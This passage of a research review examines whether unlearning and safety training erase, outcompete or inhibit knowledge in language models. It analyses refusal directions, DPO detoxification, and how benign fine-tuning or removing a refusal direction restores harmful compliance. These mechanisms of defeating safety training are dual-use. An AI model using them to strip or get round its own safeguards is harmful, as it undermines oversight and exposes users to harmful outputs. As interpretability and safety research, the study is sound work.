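Another of their measurements is harder to explain by competition. They passed the representations in the middle layers straight to the model's output weights, a technique called the logit lens, and checked whether the right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If the model had simply lost the fact, the right answer should win half the time. After gradient difference, it won only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. One strengthened rival could hardly cause this, because the wrong answers were chosen at random. An inhibitor may have suppressed the right answer,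 but the penalty could also have reversed the association itself, so that the question lowered the right answer's score and no intact memory remained underneath.

### What comes back after retraining

If unlearning hides facts but leaves them intact, disturbing whatever hides them should bring back even facts that are not in the new training data. Yang and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. They also tested their own method, SSIUU, which adds a penalty to gradient difference to discourage negative influence from growing. Before unlearning, Llama answered 92% of the questions correctly and Qwen 79%.

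| Unlearning method | Llama 3.2 3B after retraining | Qwen 2.5 3B after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 53% |
| RMU | 53% | 42% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 28% |
| NPO | 18% | 23% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 5% |

Yang and colleagues used only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every model started at zero. Each question had three options, so a model whose knowledge had been erased would rise to about 33% if it guessed afresh after retraining, and would stay lower if it mostly kept its earlier answers. The scores for NPO and SSIUU are therefore equally compatible with complete erasure and with an inhibitor that survived the retraining.

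The sample was also small. The forget set was 5% of 664 questions, or about 33, and unlearning stopped once accuracy on them had fallen to a third. That left about 20 questions for each test, so on Llama the gap between NPO and SSIUU is less than one question. The gap between gradient ascent and either of them is much too large to attribute to the small sample.

Yang and colleagues did not retrain a model that had never known the facts. Such a model might score above 33%, since a celebrity's name often hints at a nationality. They could have built this control in their second set of experiments, which used invented authors whom the model learned about just before unlearning. In those experiments, they scored each answer by how much of the correct wording it contained. Retraining raised the score from 18 to 32 after SSIUU and from 19 to 45 after gradient difference. Without the control, it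 is unclear how much of either rise came from surviving facts and how much from learning how such answers are usually worded.

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, used material that largely avoids this problem. One of their datasets pairs made-up names with random birth years, so relearning some of them cannot reveal the others. A Llama model with 8 billion weights answered 99% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 24% after gradient ascent. After retraining on part of the forget set, it answered 87% of the remaining questions correctly. With RMU, accuracy rose similarly, from 36% to 89%. Most of the birth years must have survived in the weights. With NPO, accuracy rose only from 71% to 78%, but the model had forgotten little before retraining.

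Guo and colleagues attribute such recoveries to "cover layers", a few layers that learn to mask what the others still hold. This is the inhibitor hypothesis applied to layers instead of neurons. To keep cover layers from forming, they took blocks of layers from the unlearned model, put them back into the original model, froze everything else and continued unlearning. With this method, accuracy on the birth years was 37% after unlearning and only 44% after retraining.

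SSIUU and this method each block one way a network could hide a fact, and less of the fact then comes back. This is better evidence than attribution scores alone because it comes from changing the training. On Llama, adding the extra penalty to gradient difference cut recovery from 48% to 15%. But blocking one way of hiding a fact also forces the training to make its changes elsewhere. Guo and colleagues' method concentrates the unlearning on the layers it selects, and might damage the memories there more thoroughly even if inhibition had never hidden them.

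### Recovery without a penalty

Hinton and Plaut found in 1987 that old associations can return after partial retraining in networks that have no inhibitor, so their return does not by itself show inhibition. The same objection applies to language models that unlearn by a method that does not penalize the answer.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026) compared gradient ascent and NPO with random-label training, which replaces the right answers with random ones and applies the ordinary loss. Random-label training makes the old answer less likely only as a side effect of making others more likely. Xu, Yue and colleagues had Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code one after another, then briefly retrained it on the same texts. They also tested it on similar texts from the retain set. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on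 the texts to be forgotten and 65.5% on the retain-set texts.

| Unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate learning rate | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, moderate learning rate | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
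| Random labels, high learning rate | 0.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Random labels caused a deeper collapse than gradient ascent at the moderate learning rate, and the model recovered just as fully, so recovery after relearning does not show that a penalty has built an inhibitor.

Accuracy on the forget set could have returned partly because the model learned those texts again. The last two columns are more informative because they cover the retain set, which was not part of the relearning. With random labels, accuracy on the retain set rose from 0.4% to 65.3%, which suggests a shared loss of access. However, accuracy here measures how well the model handles a kind of text, so the result is weak evidence about individual facts.

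Measurements inside the model fit this reading. Xu and colleagues measured how far each layer's average representation had moved along the two main directions of the original model's representations. After gradient ascent at the moderate learning rate, the average distance on the forget set was 11.5, and relearning reduced it to 1.4. At the high rate, the distance was 133, and relearning reduced it only to 105. The distance before relearning therefore helped predict whether the model would recover, whereas accuracy could not, because it had collapsed in both cases.

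Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether it is reversible and whether it also harms other abilities. A single round of unlearning usually caused mild, reversible forgetting, and many strong rounds caused general, permanent damage. Unlearning aims for permanent forgetting of the target alone, which they found only when they used an easier relearning test, training the model on unrelated text. With a method that updates only the most influential weights, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and this training raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, so unrelated text may be too weak a test.

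An inhibitor aimed at one skill should suppress that skill wherever it is needed and leave other skills intact. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested how far random-label forgetting spreads. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to answer 21 kinds of two-option question, then trained it on random labels until its answers to the training questions were near random. On new questions of the same kind, the results varied widely. The model lost the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it still answered 86% of new questions from an easy science test correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Using 100 examples instead of 1,000, or labels that were always wrong instead of random, made little difference.

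Training the model on random labels for science questions left it able to answer other science questions but made it guess when judging sentences. Whether it lost a skill depended mostly on the skill itself and much less on which skill the training was meant to remove. The model lost a skill more easily if it had been less confident in its answers and if its representations of the questions varied less.

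This pattern resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found with new facts, because the right answer has only a small lead when confidence is low, and questions with similar representations overlap more. It does not suggest a targeted inhibitor. The match with interference is loose, though, since both relationships were weak and neither held for individual questions within a task.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden representations, to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe was about as accurate after the forgetting as before, even for skills the model had lost. The information was still there, and training on random labels had changed only how the model used it. So a model can stop giving right answers while keeping the information behind them, even if training never penalised those answers.

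### Judged against a model that never knew

Accuracy on the forget set cannot show whether a model has forgotten the right amount. *Position* reserves the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data. By that standard, a lower score is not always better, because the retrained model would still get some answers right by guessing or inference. Guessing on three-option questions would get about a third right, so a model that gets every one wrong still has information about the answers. The paper classifies gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, RMU as obfuscation, training on replacement answers as editing, and training on "I don't know" as refusal. These labels describe what a method aims to change, so "suppression" does not imply an inhibitor.

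The retrained model is also a useful reference for comparing hidden representations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that information about the forget set can still be recovered from a model's hidden representations even when its outputs suggest that it has forgotten.

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned the comparison into a score. They used a Llama model with a billion weights and a set of invented authors, which made it possible to train one version on everything and another without the authors to be forgotten. Activation patching means copying hidden representations from one model into another while it runs. The procedure has three steps:

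1. Run the full model on a question and its answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its representations with those of the model that never saw the fact, and record how far the log-probability falls. Call this drop $\Delta_{\text{never}}$.
3. Do the same with representations from the unlearned model, and call the drop $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$.

The ratio $\Delta_{\text{unl}}/\Delta_{\text{never}}$, clipped to between 0 and 1, measures how much of the fact that layer has lost. In one example, the model had to recall that an author writes historical fiction. At layer 13, representations from the never-trained model lowered the log-probability by 1.30 and those from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.30, so the layer had lost 23% of the fact. The final score averages over layers, giving more weight to those where the never-trained model makes more difference.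 As a check, Lee and colleagues scored a model trained without half of the forget set and got 0.50.

In the same example, the measured loss was 80% with the logit lens and 21% with patching. Unlearning had changed the representations so that the output weights could no longer decode them directly, but the later layers of the full model still could. A change in format can therefore look like a lost fact under the logit lens, which also weakens Yang and colleagues' evidence from the middle layers.

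The scores suggest that penalties change more than the output. Training a model to say "I don't know" with the ordinary loss adds a rival answer without penalising the right one, and it never scored above 0.25 at any setting. In one such model, the score was below 0.05 for names, titles and descriptions but 0.62 for yes-or-no questions, where "I don't know" comes closer to contradicting the answer. A related method teaches the same reply but also penalises the right answer, and the version with the best overall results scored 0.69. Gradient difference scored 0.52, NPO 0.62 and RMU 0.67. Lee and colleagues chose these versions partly for their performance on other tests, so small differences between methods mean little, but the larger gap between adding a rival and penalising the answer is harder to explain this way.

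A high score could still come from either erasure or inhibition. If earlier layers of the unlearned model add a signal against the answer to the representation, patching carries that signal into the full model, where it lowers the answer's probability just as a missing fact would. A ratio above 1 would be the most useful clue, because it would mean that the unlearned model's representations make the answer less likely than complete ignorance does, as one would expect from an inhibitor or a reversed association. But Lee and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and acknowledge that their score cannot detect this effect.

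They also ran the control that Yang and colleagues lacked, training the unlearned models and the never-trained model on the forget set for one epoch and comparing how much each improved. The unlearned models gained far more. On a scale where 1 means equal gains, the gains in overlap between the models' answers and the correct wording scored 0.20. For a single pair of models, this score would mean that one gained about nine times as much as the other. These are real savings, and they show that something survived unlearning, regardless of what had kept it from appearing.

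### Unlearning by deliberate interference

If competition is enough to make a memory inaccessible, it should be possible to unlearn something by teaching rivals. Ranjan, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Competition*, took this idea from the psychology of retroactive interference and applied it to image generators. Such a model produces a picture by starting from noise and repeatedly predicting which part of it to remove. To make it forget birds, their method, SurgUn, pairs the prompt for a bird with 100 unrelated distractors, such as candles, cheese and buildings. The loss for the most common type of generator is

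$$L = \log E\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon_d\rVert^2 - \log E\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon_u\rVert^2$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the noise the model predicts for the prompt, $\epsilon_d$ is the correct prediction for a distractor, $\epsilon_u$ is the correct prediction for the unwanted concept, and $E$ is an average over examples. The first term draws the model towards the distractors, which is the A-B, A-C design in another form. The second rewards it for moving away from the bird. Despite the paper's title, then, SurgUn combines competition with a penalty on the target.

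When Ranjan and colleagues used distractors to remove objects from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a classifier failed to find the removed object in 95% of the pictures prompted to show it, and accuracy on other objects was 93%. With an older method, ESD, the figures were 92% and 56%. Larger sets of distractors worked better, as interference theory would predict.

The results with new prompts are harder to explain by competition. McGeoch's theory predicts that an old memory should return when the cue changes. After SurgUn removed "cat", prompts for a kitten or a tabby produced no recognisable cats, while ESD still produced them in 29% and 38% of cases. Prompts for a lynx still worked 85% of the time with SurgUn. The penalty may have damaged the concept itself. Competition could also explain the results, because the model probably represents "kitten" much as it represents "cat",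 so rivals learned for one would carry over to the other, and less so to "lynx". Ranjan and colleagues did not test relearning, which could have shown whether the model still stored the concept.

The number of rivals may also affect how easily an unwanted concept can be recovered. ESD tended to replace the concept with one or two others, while SurgUn's replacements were spread over about 30 classes. Prompts altered to recover violent images succeeded about half the time with ESD and 6% to 12% of the time with SurgUn. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that a single replacement leaves a stable route back to the old concept. If so, removing one rival would reveal little about a model that has dozens, and researchers using that test could mistake widespread competition for inhibition.

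Other methods for image generators map each unwanted concept to a single replacement, called an anchor. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the weight changes these methods produce. Mapping different concepts to the same anchor led to very similar changes, so the anchor mattered more than the concept being removed. This would be expected if the anchor overwrites the concept, whereas an inhibitor built for a particular concept should differ between concepts.

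## Safety training as learned inhibition, and how it is lost

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, whereas safety training usually aims only to change how a model uses it. After pretraining, a model tends to continue almost any text with similar text, and after instruction tuning, it tends to help with almost any request. Training the model to refuse, or to avoid toxic language, could erase these tendencies, teach a new response that outcompetes them, or inhibit the harmful continuation itself.

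Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In this case the refusals are the older memory, and the new training may overwrite them, outcompete them or make them inaccessible.

### The search for a refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in each chat model they studied depended on a single direction in its hidden representations. They estimated this direction from the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, recounts that the models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction and refused harmless ones when they added it.

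The first result shows that safety training had not erased the old behaviour, since the models resumed it without relearning anything. But it does not distinguish competition from inhibition. The direction might raise the logits of words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", or lower the logits of words that begin a helpful answer, and in either case the models would give helpful answers again without it.

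Later work found more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) described families of directions, arranged in a cone, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, some on safety grounds and others because the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety refusals lay closer to one another than to the rest. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all refusals share, along with features specific to each kind that shape the refusal's wording.

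This favours competition over inhibition. An inhibitor of harmful continuations would not need to carry any wording, and would not be expected to activate when a request is merely vague. Specific wording and activation on vague requests seem to be features of a learned response.

Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the request and the second just before the answer. They showed that a model can stop refusing while it still represents the request as harmful. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that safety training mainly strengthens refusal. According to the paper, attention layers detect that a request is harmful and feed-forward layers produce the refusal signal. Training strengthens this signal, especially in late layers and at the start of the answer, but does not consistently make harmfulness easier to read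 from the representations.

### Which weights carry refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They used two pairs of models and tested each hybrid on sets of 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In the first pair, copying all the feed-forward weights produced 17 to 27 refusals per set, while copying all the attention weights produced 2 to 10. In the second pair, copying the feed-forward weights produced 4 to 21 refusals, and copying the attention weights produced 0 to 5.

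They then copied feed-forward weights four layers at a time, always adding the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding a further block at some point reduced the number of refusals, so the blocks' effects were not additive. Copying all the feed-forward weights in the first pair also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

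These results are compatible with the strong writing that *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found near the output, because a middle block may start a process that the late layers complete. However, the prompt sets were small, and the safe model in the second pair had also received general instruction tuning that its partner lacked, so some of the copied weights may have made the hybrid behave like a chat model. The experiments locate weights sufficient to produce refusals, but cannot show whether those weights support the refusal or suppress the harmful answer.

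### Training away toxic text

Studies of toxic language come closer to making that distinction. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, one preferred and one not. Write $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the probabilities of the two continuations, and $p_+^0$ and $p_-^0$ for their values before training. The loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{p_+}{p_+^0} - \log\frac{p_-}{p_-^0}\right)$$

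where $\beta$ is a setting that scales the comparison. Making the polite continuation ten times likelier raises $m$ by exactly as much as making the toxic one ten times less likely. The loss therefore rewards a stronger rival and a weaker target equally, and only the inside of the trained model can reveal which one it learned. Negative preference optimization, one of the unlearning objectives, keeps only the part that penalises the unwanted text.

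Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small model from OpenAI, with 24,576 pairs. They looked at the feed-forward layers, each of which adds up contributions from its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the representation that enters the layer, and $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to it. The function $f$ turns that response into an activation $a_i$, which scales the neuron's fixed output $v_i$. In some neurons, $v_i$ raised the logits of swear words and insults.

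Training lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text. The weights hardly changed, and their cosine similarity to their old values was above 0.99 throughout the model. The toxic neurons kept their $k_i$ and $v_i$, but they became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved $x$ away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues call this movement an offset. They also intervened inside the trained model and brought the score back to 0.458, so the capacity for toxic text had survived. The published version of their study also covers Llama 2.

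If an association stays intact but its output falls without a stronger rival, that would count as inhibition of the output. The offset partly fits that description. It also moved the representations of different prompts in a consistent direction, as the common shift does when a network loses access to many facts at once. The model's word choices are also consistent with competition. Before training, a swear word was the most likely next token after the prompt "You are such a piece of", but after training it ranked third, behind "work" and "art".

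Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. They took four models before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

The rest came from small changes spread across the feed-forward layers. Neurons whose outputs point towards toxicity tended to become less active, and those whose outputs point the opposite way tended to become more active. DPO lowered Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241. When only the neurons that had moved away from toxicity were set to their post-DPO activations in the original model, the score fell to 0.278. In GPT-2 and Mistral, the same procedure reduced toxicity more than DPO did, probably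 because it left out the many neurons that had moved towards toxicity.

The opposing neurons are the clearest candidates for inhibitors. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of some of these neurons' outputs, the nearest tokens were swear words, so these neurons lower the logits of swear words when active. This evidence is more specific than the added negative influence that *Erase or Hide?* found in unlearned models, which could also come from support for a competing output.

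But few of these neurons are likely to be dedicated inhibitors. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, by whether their outputs pointed towards toxicity and whether their activations were positive before training. In Llama, each group held between 24% and 26% of the neurons, roughly what we would expect by chance if most were related to toxicity only by accident. DPO seems to have reduced toxic words through the sum of many slight adjustments, which inhibited the output without a separate part of the network to do the inhibiting.

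### When harmless training weakens refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 versions of eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on harmless data. Three datasets contained general instructions, and two contained narrow tasks (mathematics problems and medical exam questions). In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among the seven main models fine-tuned with LoRA, the instruction data caused such a rise in 54 of 63 cases, while the task data did so only when OLMo 2 13B was trained on mathematics.

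To find out whether these models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They measured how well a probe separates the two kinds of request by

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average probe score for one kind of request and $s$ is the typical spread of scores within a kind. Retention is $d'$ after fine-tuning divided by $d'$ before. They measured it at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer, which belongs to the standard text that hands the turn to the model.

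| Median retention | End of request, refusals weakened | End of request, refusals kept | Before answer, refusals weakened | Before answer, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harmfulness probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Same probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe refitted after fine-tuning | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Probe for the length of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

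At the end of the request, the distinction survived even in a model that answered 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it had shrunk, and more so in models that had lost more of their refusals (a rank correlation of −0.87). Retention for the length probe, a control, also fell before the answer, so fine-tuning disturbs that position in general, but the harmfulness probe tracked the loss of refusals much more closely. The refitted probe recovered part of the separation, so some of the change was in how the model represented the distinction. Neither probe recovered the rest.

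A shared loss of access could explain how quickly this happened. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, median retention before the answer was already 0.50 after 25 of 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45. By then, harmful answers had made less than half of their eventual rise. However, a simple common shift would have moved all the requests together, whereas harmless requests kept their scores and harmful ones drifted towards them, some much further than others. The requests that a model went on to answer had drifted furthest. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the loss of refusals, because a probe shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

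In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of words that typically open a refusal with those of words that open a compliant answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training on 10,000 examples, after which it answered none of their harmful requests. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions, it answered 60% of the harmful requests. In the middle and late layers, the refusal logits still rose as before, but the compliance logits rose earlier and ended higher.

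Guo and colleagues conclude that compliance overrides a refusal signal that is still present, which would be competition. A loss of inhibition could produce the same pattern. If safety training had been suppressing the compliance logits, they would also rise once later training removed that suppression. Logits from the model before its safety training would help distinguish the two explanations, but Guo and colleagues compare only the safe model with its fine-tuned version.

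In another experiment, copying the safe model's final-layer representation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal had held over compliance. This is weak evidence about where the damage lies, because only the output weights come after the final layer, so copying its representation transfers nearly the whole prediction wherever the damage began. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying those representations restored less, since the remaining layers of the fine-tuned model could then turn the prediction back towards compliance.

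Besides refusing fewer harmful requests, the same model scored lower on a broad test of knowledge, dropping from 63% to 47%. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of changing all the weights, the knowledge score rose by two points and the share of harmful requests answered reached only 11%. That share reached 31% when they used 5,000 instructions, even with LoRA.

Conflict between the old and new training explains some of the loss. When Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data, the model answered 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on random examples. A second way of choosing examples reduced the damage in two versions of the model but increased it in a third. Overlap matters here, as in Kaplan and colleagues' work on facts, but refusals can weaken badly even when researchers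 try to avoid overlap.

### Did the refusals survive?

Guo and colleagues restored refusals with few examples. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. This quick recovery would show savings only if a model without earlier safety training needed more examples, and they did not report that comparison.

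Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, give a reason to doubt that it would need many more. They trained models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed irrelevant sentence, or a natural response that explained the particular harm. The models learned the refusal and the irrelevant sentence equally fast. Within about 100 steps, they reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful prompts outside the training data. Guo and colleagues' ten examples may therefore have taught a new refusal, and so may the ten refusals in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2.

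Testing a model without retraining it avoids this problem. When Guo and colleagues started each answer with an apology, harmful answers fell from 60% to 2% in the model with 10,000 examples of extra safety training, and from 86% to 35% in the model with only 256. An apology makes a refusal a natural continuation for any language model, so some of the fall doesn't depend on retained safety training. But the fall was larger in the model with more safety training, which suggests that some of that training had survived.

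Fixed refusals also seem more fragile. Zhang and colleagues gave pretrained models safety training with different kinds of response, then gave them ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Safety responses | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed refusal | 49% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | Fixed refusal | 24% | 87% |
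| Mistral 7B | Natural | 11% | 70% |

Both models ended up safer with natural responses than with fixed refusals, but mostly because they had started out safer. With natural responses, Qwen's safety fell by slightly more percentage points than with fixed refusals, and Mistral's fell by almost as many. Both models still kept a larger share of their initial safety with natural responses, at 58% against 50% for Qwen and 33% against 18% for Mistral. A fixed refusal is a single response competing with thousands of different answers, so anything that weakens it can release all of them.

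Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, offer evidence of overwriting. They estimated the cone of refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and followed it through further training. Harmful requests activated the cone less and less, and the cone also rotated, so restoring the old level of activity along the new cone would not fully undo the change. However, these measurements come from training on a few harmful examples, which directly trains the model against refusal, so they don't show that harmless data have the same effect. In tests with ordinary tasks, a penalty on changes within the original cone kept refusals close to their original level, but such a penalty would work equally well whether the cause was overwriting or a common shift.

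The original model's refusal direction can still be useful after harmless fine-tuning. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) edited a medical version of Llama 2 so that one layer wrote more strongly along that direction. This lowered the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the medical model's own refusal direction lowered it only to 25%.

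The edit only amplifies the layer's existing output along the direction, so its success suggests that a refusal signal had survived in its old form and that later layers still responded to it. But the medical model already refused all the plain harmful requests before the edit, so it improved only on adversarial tests. The same edit might also strengthen refusal in a model that had lost nothing.

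These results fit a mixture of causes. The models still represent harm and keep some of the mechanisms for refusing, but the link between the two has weakened, and compliance now competes more strongly with refusal.

### How extinguished responses return

Barnes and Underwood compared the forgetting of a first list to extinction in animals, which the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had studied in dogs. He trained the dogs to salivate at a signal for food, such as the sound of a metronome. When he then repeated the signal without food, they gradually stopped salivating, but after a rest they salivated to it again. Pavlov concluded that extinction had inhibited the response without destroying it. In support, he noted that an unexpected distraction during extinction could briefly bring the response back.

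Mark Bouton reviewed the later evidence in *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (2004). Three forms of recovery are especially relevant:

- *Spontaneous recovery* is the return of the response after time has passed, as in Pavlov's dogs.
- *Renewal* is its return in a different place. A rat learns to fear a tone that comes with a shock in one chamber, and loses the fear when it hears the tone alone in another. Back in the first chamber, it fears the tone again.
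- *Reinstatement* is its return after the original outcome occurs by itself. If the rat receives a few shocks without the tone after extinction, it may fear the tone again when tested in the same place.

Bouton explains all three by treating extinction as new learning that depends heavily on context. The tone acquires two meanings, like an ambiguous word, and the surroundings determine which one the animal retrieves. In his model, the original link between tone and shock remains, and extinction adds an inhibitory link that works only when the tone and the extinction context occur together. He counts time as part of the context, so spontaneous recovery is renewal caused by a change of time instead of place. The original link depends less on context than the inhibitory one, so moving the animal to a third chamber can also bring the fear back.

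### How far the parallel holds

Safety training resembles extinction in leaving much of the old behaviour intact. Its effect also seems to depend partly on context. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse less when they have to answer with a single letter, as in a multiple-choice test. This looks like renewal, since the content of a request can stay the same while the setting is no longer ordinary conversation.

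However, any learned response may fail to carry over to an unfamiliar setting, but renewal in Bouton's sense also requires the response learned second to depend more on context than the one learned first. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that languages share a refusal direction. This limits the parallel, because it means refusal is not tied to the exact wording in which a model learned it.

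Harmless instruction data resemble the shocks in reinstatement. They reinforce the old outcome, a helpful answer, without presenting the harmful requests that safety training had linked to refusal. Cao and colleagues found the change in the standard text before the answer, which is the same in every conversation, much as the chamber is the same for every shock. If fine-tuning links this text to helping, the model could also become more likely to help with harmful requests. This is only a possible explanation, and it does not show why individual requests drift differently.

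The parallel is weaker where fine-tuning damages the learned refusal itself. Bouton's explanation of recovery assumes that the animal still has the extinction learning but fails to retrieve it. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, so the old behaviour may return because the newer learning is gone. Guo and colleagues' apology test suggests that some of the newer learning survives, but it does not rule out partial loss.

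Even close parallels with extinction would not prove that safety training works by inhibition. In ordinary extinction the animal learns that nothing follows the signal, but safety training also teaches the model what to say instead. The nearest animal procedure is counterconditioning, in which a tone that used to predict a shock comes to predict food. Bouton found the same kinds of recovery after counterconditioning, even though the animal had learned a competing outcome. The return of an old response therefore shows that it survived, but not whether inhibition or a competing response had suppressed it.

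Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in language models. A model's weights do not change while it is stored or in use, so the same prompt under the same conditions will produce the same probabilities a year later, and a refusal cannot fade simply because time has passed. People may write different requests by then, and the model may refuse fewer of them, but that would be renewal.

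## Experiments that would tell the accounts apart

A single test is rarely enough to decide between the accounts. For example, starting a model's answers with an apology brought back many refusals. This suggested that some safety training had survived, but didn't show what had kept it from working. Running several tests on the same model narrows the possible explanations, because each account predicts a different pattern of results.

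| Test | Competition | Overwriting | Inhibition | Shared loss of access | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent cue | Answer returns | Answer stays lost | Stays lost, unless only the old cue triggers the inhibitor | Returns only if the cue escapes the shift | The model may process both cues alike |
| Excluding the rival and ranking the rest | Right answer comes first | Rank falls towards chance | Rank can fall below chance | Right answer comes first once the whole favoured group is out | Training may have strengthened many rivals |
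| Removing a suspected inhibitor | No return, unless the component supported the rival | No return | Right answers return | No return, unless the component carried the shift | Removal may simply undo some training |
| Savings against a model that never learned the fact | Large | Small or none | Large if the association is intact | Large, even for facts left out of the retraining | Some answers are easy to guess |
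| Halving the learning rate | Loss takes twice as many steps | Four times as many, if random drift does the damage | Twice as many | Twice as many, and the loss may reverse | The learning rate also changes how much the model forgets |
| Recall against restudy, with equal gains | Equal forgetting | Depends on how the weight changes overlap | More forgetting after recall | Equal, if both shift the representations alike | The two kinds of practice rarely teach equally well |

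Forgetting may well have several causes at once, so the useful result is how much of the loss each test accounts for.

### Changing the cue

An independent cue is useful only if training on the old cue does not also train the new one. Asking in another language may not meet this condition, because *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that the weights a model uses for a task overlap substantially across languages. Removing the shared weights caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing those specific to one language mainly affected that language. If the model still fails to give the answer in French, a competing answer learned in English may have carried over.

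Experimenters can measure beforehand how much the new cue also triggers answers learned for the old cue. They would teach a spare copy of the model a rival answer to the old cue, then see how much this training raises the rival's probability when the model is given the new cue. Psychologists have no such check, which left Camp and Anderson arguing over whether people who see "monkey" silently think of "fruit".

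The new cue must also retrieve the fact before the fine-tuning. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model that has read only "Moreau was born in Ostrel" may therefore never have been able to name Moreau when asked who was born in the village.

Experimenters should also test every kind of fact in both the practice format and one that the practice never used. The context account, which *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting and Context* defends for people, suggests that anything familiar from practice, including the question format, could lead the model back to the practised answers.

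### Ranking what remains

Excluding rival answers is a fair test only if experimenters choose in advance which answers to exclude, because removing enough wrong answers always leaves the right one ranked first. Palit and colleagues split the possible answers in half before any training. After 500 training steps, the right answer still ranked first within its half for 83% of the old facts.

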